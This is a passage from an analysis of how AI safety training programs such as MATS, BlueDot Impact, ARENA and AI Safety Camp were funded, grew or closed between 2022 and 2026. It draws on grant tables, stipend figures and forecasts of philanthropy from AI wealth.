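Lundin argued that the field now lacked organisations more than money. A donor can give a large sum only if there is an organisation that can hire people and spend the money. In his view, the field had many ways to find and train people, such as fellowships, courses and grants for learning new skills, but far fewer ways to start the organisations that would employ them. He thought more people would become founders if they did not have to give up a secure job for months of uncertain fundraising. A first grant of $25,000 could determine whether a pilot project went ahead.

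The LTFF's experience supports part of this argument, since more training would have lengthened its 2023 queue of MATS graduates unless employers also grew. But Lundin was raising money for new organisations when he made it, and he did not compare the number of graduates with the number of jobs. Even if the field has enough training programs, some of them may still lack money.

EA Funds' *Transformative AI Fund* lists training for researchers and practitioners, along with field-building, among the work the new fund supports. A new course could apply for funding for its first cohort, and an existing program could apply for a new project. A program that needs salaries for its twelfth edition fits less well, even if the sum is within the fund's usual range. Manifund had similarly left yearly budgets to larger funders.

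The fund would also start with only enough money for 36 grants of $25,000 or six of $150,000. Lundin was seeking more donations and thought the field could use several times that amount.

### Forecasts of giving from AI wealth

Much of the argument for acting quickly relies on Nan Ransohoff's estimate, cited by Lundin, that wealth from AI could add $37 billion to $100 billion a year to the amount that people intend to give. Even the lower figure is more than a thousand times what the LTFF paid out in its lifetime. Ransohoff expected much of the early spending to go towards making the transition to advanced AI go well, but the estimate covers philanthropy in general, not AI safety or training programs specifically. People may also give less than they intend or take many years to give it.

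Employees of a private company usually cannot sell their shares freely, so they may be wealthy long before they have cash to donate. The timing of the donations therefore depended partly on when AI companies went public. In September, *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) put the next wave of funding at $40 billion a year and linked it to two IPOs. Anthropic had gone public by late November.

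Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, had already raised its 2026 funding for GiveWell's recommended charities, mostly in global health, from $175 million to $1 billion. It did so because it expected more money later, but it called the increase a one-off surge and warned that future funding was far from guaranteed. Lundin thought AI safety needed a similar surge so that new organisations would be ready when larger donations came.

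But most of this wealth depends on the same industry. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asked how likely the leading AI companies were to lose about 80% of their value or revenue within two years. One person he consulted reported an estimate of 10% from Claude and said their own would be higher if anything. Chen suspected that Tallinn and Moskovitz also had much of their wealth tied to AI. A crash could then reduce gifts from old and new donors at once, as FTX's failure and the fall in technology shares had done in 2022. Another commenter suggested that the lost funding might matter less than it seems, because slower AI progress could make that funding less valuable too.

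### What had reached training programs by late 2026

By mid-November, Lightcone Commons had decided its first grants and published a report on what they funded. Readers can check that report for how much training programs received, since the $15 million to $25 million was only an expectation from before the round. Lundin had promised the Transformative AI Fund's first quarterly report by the end of the year.

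Other funders were offering sums that the LTFF could not have matched. In September Coefficient Giving opened Project Tailwind, a call for founders of AI safety organisations. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 451*, it offers up to $2 million to develop an idea and up to $20 million to build an organisation, with more for exceptional teams. The post also says that institutional money is plentiful and that billionaires have most of the obvious projects covered.

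Another call that month, from the Astralis Foundation and Macroscopic Ventures, explicitly included training. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 453*, it also covered research, public writing and new organisations, all concerned with what countries other than the United States and China can do about AI. Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* puts the budget at around $10 million and most grants at $100,000 to $2 million. The smallest courses need far less than $100,000, and they would have to fit the subject.

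At least one program could afford generous stipends for a new cohort. New_ Public's *Bulletin Board* advertised the Generator Residency, a three-month program in Berkeley for people who want to bring others into AI safety. It would pay residents $8,500 a month from January 2027. Stipends for five residents would total $127,500, slightly more than the basic budget for AI Safety Camp's twelfth edition. The residency has costs that the camp avoids by meeting online, but the comparison shows how unevenly money was reaching programs that prepare newcomers.

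Applicants still had to compete for evaluators' attention. Mowshowitz (2026) reported in *Introducing Lightcone Commons* that the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2026 round had more money and better projects than before, but also more than 200 applications after an initial filter. Recommenders were supposed to spend about 30 hours on the round, or about nine minutes per application. He spent longer and still felt short of time. He would also happily have directed far more money to the projects he chose than the round had available.

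In November, Lightcone Commons' *Apply for funding* still warned applicants in India and Russia that it probably could not send them grants. An applicant in India had suggested paying for research under a contract instead, and Habryka had agreed to look into it.

Small donors had fewer established funds to choose from. Longview Philanthropy was closing its Emerging Challenges Fund, to which 2,171 donors had given $1.5 million in 2025. Its private Frontier AI Fund, which had supported 18 organisations in its first nine months, offered its first grant report to people considering gifts of more than $100,000. Giving What We Can's *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* explains that the charity had relied on the LTFF and the Emerging Challenges Fund to distribute its donors' money. The charity approached eight possible replacements, but only one, a nuclear weapons fund, was ready for evaluation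 in 2026. The charity planned to evaluate the Transformative AI Fund in early 2027 and hold at least part of the donations it received from October until then.

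## Which programs grew, shrank or closed

Two training programs grew several times larger between 2022 and late 2026. MATS grew from a cohort of 30 to one of 120, and BlueDot Impact, which runs free online courses, grew from 400 participants a year to thousands. AI Safety Camp and Apart Research survived through repeated appeals for funding. Arkose closed for lack of money, and the founder of AI Safety Support decided to close it even though large grants were still coming.

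The table covers ten programs. An empty cell means an unknown number, not zero.

| Program | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | Main known funders | Latest known state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATS | 30 (early cohort) | 60 (summer) | 63 (winter) | about 100 a cohort | 120 (summer) | Open Philanthropy | Growing |
| BlueDot Impact | 400 | 900 | 3,500 | | | Open Philanthropy | Growing |
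| ARENA | | | | 20 to 30 a cohort | | Open Philanthropy | Running in 2025 |
| AI Safety Camp | | 52 | 130 | | | SFF, LTFF, small donors | Raising money for 2027 |
| PIBBSS | | | | | | LTFF, SFF | Receiving grants in December 2025 |
| Apart Research's fellowship | | | | 105 since it began | | Open Philanthropy, LTFF, SFF | Running in November 2025 |
| Center on Long-Term Risk | 14 in courses, 9 fellows | | | | | | 2023 courses and fellowship depended on an appeal |
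| ML Safety Scholars | up to 100 | | | | | Future Fund | Lost its funder in November 2022 |
| Arkose | | | | 311 calls since December 2023 | | SFF | Closed in 2025 |
| AI Safety Support | | | | | | Open Philanthropy | Closing from 2023 |

Participant counts are useful for following one program over time, but not for comparing programs. BlueDot counts people who took an online course, MATS counts fellows who work full time for two or three months, and Arkose counted people who had a single conversation.

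AI Safety Camp more than doubled its number of participants between 2023 and 2024, even though its organisers had lost their salaries.

### MATS

Open Philanthropy was MATS's largest known funder, but at first it paid other organisations rather than MATS itself. According to MATS's *Financial Transparency*, the program's fiscal sponsor before 2024 was the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), a charity that received and managed money for it. AI Safety Support paid the scholars' stipends. Conjecture, an AI safety company, provided office space in London for scholars who continued their research there after a cohort in Berkeley.

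Grants for MATS went to different organizations. Open Philanthropy's *Conjecture — SERI MATS (2023)* is the second of two grants to Conjecture, and Good Ventures' *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — MATS (November 2023)* covers two payments to BERI. The program's own new charity received Good Ventures' *MATS Research — MATS Program 6.0 + 7.0* and *MATS Research — AI Safety Research Expenses (2025)*, the latter for project extensions.

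| Date | Recipient | Amount | Purpose | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Conjecture | $457,380 | London extension | Open Philanthropy |
| November 2022 | AI Safety Support | $1,538,000 | Third cohort | Open Philanthropy |
| April 2023 | Conjecture | $245,000 | Collaboration on MATS | Open Philanthropy |
| June 2023 | AI Safety Support | $1,240,840 | Fourth cohort | Open Philanthropy |
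| November 2023 | BERI | $2,641,368 | MATS in general | Good Ventures |
| November 2023 | AI Safety Support | $732,631 | Winter 2023–24 cohort | Open Philanthropy |
| May 2024 | AI Safety Support | $2,381,609 | MATS in general | Open Philanthropy |
| June 2024 | MATS Research | $3,382,029 | Sixth and seventh programs | Good Ventures |
| October 2024 | AI Safety Support | $709,567 | Extension for up to 10 mentors and scholars | Longterm Wiki |
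| March 2025 | MATS Research | $2,321,550 | Extensions after winter 2024–25 | Good Ventures |

These grants add up to about $15.6 million, including $2.0 million in 2022, $4.9 million in 2023 and $6.5 million in 2024. The true totals are higher because the records also mention support in April 2022, a separate grant to BERI in 2023 and another grant in December 2024.

Open Philanthropy may later have given MATS a much larger grant. Longterm Wiki's *Field Building Analysis* lists $23.6 million for general support, more than all the grants in the table together. This figure needs checking against the funder's own record, because the same page says AI Safety Camp lasts one to two weeks, when it lasts for months, and gives BlueDot's cost per student as both $440 and $140. In a later appeal, Kidd called MATS "well-funded by Coefficient Giving", which is consistent with a grant of that size.

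MATS was short of money in the winter of 2023–24, according to its retrospective by Rocket, Vaughan and colleagues. Mentors wanted more scholars than MATS could afford, so its leaders gave each place to the mentor for whom they thought another scholar would be most valuable. MATS could pay for coding tests for only 20% to 32% of each mentor's applicants.

In winter 2023–24, MATS had less money than its mentors could have used, but its cohort of 63 scholars was still slightly larger than the previous one, which had 60 scholars and 15 mentors (Rocket, Gil and colleagues, *MATS Summer 2023 Retrospective*). AI Safety Camp could not pay its two organisers that winter.

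MATS made room for more people by paying each of them less. Stipends in summer 2023 were $40 an hour, or $6,400 for four full-time weeks. When MATS surveyed its alumni, the average respondent would have taken part for $2,160 a month, and 35% would have come for nothing. MATS and AI Safety Support therefore cut the winter stipend to $30 an hour, or $4,800 a month, which would have satisfied 85% of the alumni. The retrospective estimates that the cut made room for about 18 more scholars. (A later MATS analysis gives $4,800 for summer 2023 too, but the retrospective was written closer to the event and explains the change, so it is probably right.)

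The estimate of 18 extra scholars is plausible if the stipends came from a fixed sum. If AI Safety Support's $732,631 grant was for stipends and the winter program lasted ten weeks, as later ones did, each scholar would have received $16,000 at the old rate and $12,000 at the new one. The grant would then have covered about 46 scholars before the cut and 61 after it. Other money must have paid for the extra scholars' housing and offices.

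According to the retrospective, the survey could not include people who decided not to apply because the stipend was too low. MATS had heard of one such person. Someone with savings can accept a lower stipend more easily than someone with dependants, so the cut may have changed who applied without reducing the number of good applicants.

Smaller donors also added to the cohort. MATS says the $190,000 it raised on Manifund in 2023 paid for 8.5 extra scholars that winter at $22,400 each, or 13% of the cohort. By the time MATS was fundraising for summer 2025, Kidd put the total number of scholars funded by Manifund donations at about 11.

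MATS deliberately saved little. It was unlikely to keep a large sum for a later cohort if the money could pay for another scholar in the current one, because even the applicants it narrowly rejected were talented. This policy would be a serious risk for a program with no other protection, but MATS had an Open Philanthropy grant that covered 12 months of runway, not counting the cost of another cohort. If a cohort's funding fell short, MATS could shrink the cohort and keep its staff.

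The MATS program also became longer. Its main phase lasted eight weeks in summer 2023 and ten in winter 2024–25. The extension after the winter 2023–24 cohort had 36 scholars, up from 26. MATS offered an optional four-month extension in winter 2024–25, and another 6 to 12 months to selected participants for summer 2025. According to MATS, the summer 2026 program was to last 12 weeks, with a $15,000 stipend and $12,000 for computing.

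These extensions addressed a problem the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) had faced in 2023, when graduates with unfinished projects applied to it for income. Open Philanthropy gave $2.3 million for extensions after one cohort, almost five times the $477,000 that the LTFF spent on research during or after MATS in the 11 months to March 2024. The winter 2023–24 scholars had rated funding a greater obstacle to a career in alignment at the end of the program than at the start. Graduates who received extensions did not have to look for a grant immediately, but they would still need a job or a grant later.

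For 2026, Kidd planned to add a third fellowship each year, expand the summer and winter cohorts from 100 to 120 fellows each, and start a residency of one to two years for senior researchers. Each extra fellow would cost $40,800, or about $1.6 million for the 40 added across the two cohorts. At least two of these plans went ahead. MATS announced 120 fellows and 100 mentors for summer 2026, and opened applications for a ten-week autumn cohort with new tracks for biosecurity and for people who want to found organisations.

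The number of mentors at MATS grew faster than the number of fellows. MATS had four fellows per mentor in summer 2023 and planned to have 1.2 in summer 2026. Some mentors now belong to research groups that share fellows, so the ratio may overstate how much individual attention each fellow gets. MATS still seems to have reduced its earlier shortage of mentors' time. In the winter 2023–24 survey, 95% of mentors said that taking on another fellow would have slowed their own projects.

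Stipends recovered as the budget grew. In autumn 2026, MATS paid a stipend of $5,000 a month and provided $8,000 a month for computing. For winter 2027, it offers a stipend of $19,200 and $24,000 for computing. The computing money equals three months at the autumn rate, so the program probably lasts about three months. If it lasts 12 weeks at 40 hours a week, the stipend is $40 an hour, the same rate MATS paid before the 2023 cut, though inflation has made it worth less.

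MATS's funder, Coefficient Giving, pointed to the program's graduates as a reason for confidence. Its *2025 Letter from the CEO* repeats MATS's report that over 80% of alumni work full-time in AI safety and security. MATS's more recent figure is 75% of those who took part before 2026. It may be lower because the newest alumni have had less time to find jobs. Both figures include people who would have entered the field anyway. When asked what they would have done in the winter of 2023–24 without MATS, 24% of scholars chose independent alignment research without a mentor and 13% chose it with one.

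### BlueDot Impact

BlueDot Impact began in 2021 as reading groups at the University of Cambridge. According to its *About us* page, it launched its first AI safety course in 2022, added AI governance and biosecurity courses in 2023, and began running courses every month in 2025. If its participant figures for 2022 to 2024 are yearly, they add up to 4,800, and its total of more than 10,000 would mean that at least 5,200 people took part in 2025 and 2026.

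BlueDot Impact's funding had grown even faster. In August 2024, Open Philanthropy recommended £3,867,018 (about $5 million) over two years. Longterm Wiki's *BlueDot Impact — General Support (2024)*, a later copy of the grant record, lists only $2,468,511 and notes that the amount changed in February 2025. On its own, the copy would suggest that Open Philanthropy had lost confidence and halved the grant.

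Good Ventures records a grant of $25,649,888 to BlueDot over three years, following the August 2024 grant. The record is undated, but BlueDot reports raising $25 million in 2025, so the two figures almost certainly describe the same money. The new grant came to about $8.5 million a year, more than three times the yearly rate of the 2024 grant as first approved. The simplest explanation for the change to the 2024 grant is that the new one replaced its second year, although neither record gives a reason.

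BlueDot now reports raising $71 million in total. Its timeline lists $5 million for 2024 and $25 million for 2025, which leaves $41 million. A little of that must date from before 2024, since Open Philanthropy also supported BlueDot in July 2023. Most of the rest presumably arrived in 2026, from donors not named in the timeline.

BlueDot Impact's money also pays for in-person programs and grants. BlueDot has awarded $12.6 million in grants, more than a third of what the LTFF gave in its lifetime. People can apply at any time for up to $20,000 to test an idea or hold an event. BlueDot offers $20,000 to $200,000 to people who want to leave their jobs for the field or start a new project. Someone who would have applied to the LTFF in 2023 could therefore apply to a training organisation in 2026. BlueDot can judge its own former students well, but people who learned the subject elsewhere may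 find it harder to win a grant.

BlueDot had 20 staff in 2026 and planned to have 50 within a year. Apart Research had also planned its growth around rising donations, and it nearly closed when they stopped rising. BlueDot has far more money than Apart did, but it would spend that money much faster with 50 staff.

### ARENA

The Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator (ARENA) is an in-person machine learning engineering bootcamp for people who want to do alignment research. Conjecture received ARENA's early funding. Open Philanthropy lists a $223,569 grant to the company for ARENA, in addition to its grants for MATS.

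According to Longterm Wiki, ARENA runs two or three bootcamps a year, each lasting four to five weeks with 20 to 30 participants. That would be 40 to 90 participants a year, but this is a rough figure because the page has errors elsewhere. After the fifth bootcamp, in 2025, eight participants had confirmed full-time jobs in AI safety, which is 27% to 40% of a cohort of 20 to 30. Some of them might have found such jobs without the bootcamp.

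ARENA reached a fifth bootcamp, which is good evidence that it found regular funding. It is unclear whether the program also grew, because the size of each cohort is not available. ARENA also had some indirect help because it meets at the London Initiative for Safe AI (LISA), a research centre. Open Philanthropy's *London Initiative for Safe AI — General Support (2025)* records a grant of $1,647,005 to LISA in March 2025. Such a grant can make bootcamps cheaper or easier to run without appearing under ARENA's name.

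### Closures and changes of hands

Arkose is the clearest case of a program closing for lack of money, but even here it is hard to separate the lack of money from funders' judgment of its quality. The funders who placed it just below their bar might have supported it if they had larger budgets or a higher opinion of its work.

AI Safety Support's founder chose to close it, partly because of experience with EA Funds. Open Philanthropy had recommended more than $2.7 million to the organisation, but this was for the third and fourth MATS cohorts and could not be freely spent on other work. In 2024, after the founder had said that AI Safety Support was closing, it received another $3.1 million for MATS. It probably remained a legal entity to handle these grants while it ended its other activities. MATS had its own charity by then, so it did not have to stop when AI Safety Support, its former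 partner, closed.

A program can also outlast the organisation that started it. AI Safety Hub's Labs program became LASR Labs, one of the four research mentorship programs whose graduates Open Philanthropy praised in its review of 2024. Counting AI Safety Hub as a closed program would overlook this continued training.

Constellation's Astra Fellowship may have stopped and restarted. It ran in the same winter as MATS's 2023–24 cohort, and Kidd later wrote that former MATS staff had "(re)found[ed]" it. If it did lapse, anyone compiling a list of programs during the gap would have counted it as closed.

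The youth camps SPARC and FABRIC lost their main funder because the funder changed its strategy. The Survival and Flourishing Fund later recommended a grant that, even with all its matching money, would replace only about 15% of FABRIC's exit grant. Unless other donors made up most of the difference, FABRIC would have to shrink or close when the exit grant ran out.

Staff departures can endanger small programs as much as funding shortfalls can. When Linsefors took a break from AI Safety Camp, Kralisch was ready to take over her work. Without a replacement, the camp might have ended even though donors had given enough that year for a full edition.

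Closures are almost certainly more common than these cases suggest. Arkose published a detailed closing notice, but a volunteer who decides not to organise another summer course has little reason to write one and may no longer have funding for the time it would take. Surviving programs have strong reasons to publish because they must attract applicants and donors. Most of the figures for MATS and BlueDot come from pages written to attract one or the other.

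Grant databases do not correct this bias, because they record when money is awarded, not when a program ends. For example, the records of the 2022 grants to CHERI and the Atlas Fellowship do not show whether either program ran again. A fairer count would start with every training program that received a grant in 2022, including those nobody now mentions, and check whether each was still running in 2026.

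### Why some programs lasted

The most obvious advantage for a program is a large institutional funder. MATS and BlueDot both had one, and neither could have reached its present size on what public appeals usually raised. Open Philanthropy also supported many smaller programs. Its *ML4Good — AI Safety Bootcamps* lists a January 2025 grant of $140,382 for intensive in-person courses. Open Philanthropy also lists a grant for ERA's AI fellowships in 2025 and $461,069 for Training for Good's running costs and a fellowship in European technology policy.

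AI Safety Camp has survived without regular support from Open Philanthropy, while AI Safety Support closed despite having it. A large funder's money lets programs grow, but that growth makes it hard for them to survive if the funder leaves. Large funders also choose programs they expect to do well, some of which would have found other donors, so the survival of their grantees can't all be due to their money.

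Selectivity and well-known mentors helped MATS. According to its winter retrospective, its funding depended partly on funders' enthusiasm for that program's mentors. The LTFF had also first funded PIBBSS mainly because of its mentors. Good mentors also attract applicants. MATS accepted 15% of 429 applicants for winter 2023–24, and for the following summer it had 1,220 applicants and expected to accept 3% to 5%.

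BlueDot, whose courses take thousands of people, grew at least as fast as MATS, so a program can grow without being selective. MATS offers funders a few people whom established researchers have chosen and supervised, while BlueDot introduces many people to the field at a low cost per person. A program such as AI Safety Camp, which is smaller than BlueDot and less selective than MATS, has a harder time persuading funders.

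Location seems to matter less than the list of survivors suggests. MATS is in Berkeley, ARENA meets in London, and BlueDot moved to London in 2023 and then moved its headquarters to San Francisco in 2026. Organisers in these cities can meet mentors, employers and some funders in person. But BlueDot moved to San Francisco after it had raised $25 million, so that move could not have caused its earlier growth. Its courses are online, and so is AI Safety Camp, which has no home city. Being near mentors helps a full-time fellowship much more than an online course.

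Low costs protected AI Safety Camp, which could run a full edition with $40,000 in new donations. That is about the cost of one additional MATS fellow in 2026, yet MATS grew while its cost per additional fellow rose from $22,400 to $40,800. Arkose's calls were also cheap, but it closed because it could not pay its team for another year. Being able to operate on a small budget protects a program in a crisis. A low cost per participant may not, because the program can still have a payroll that small donors can't cover.

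The camp's ninth edition went ahead because organisers worked without pay. They could not have done this indefinitely, since Ellen and Linsefors were living on savings that the camp later had to help them rebuild. Apart Research survived its own crisis with a paid staff.
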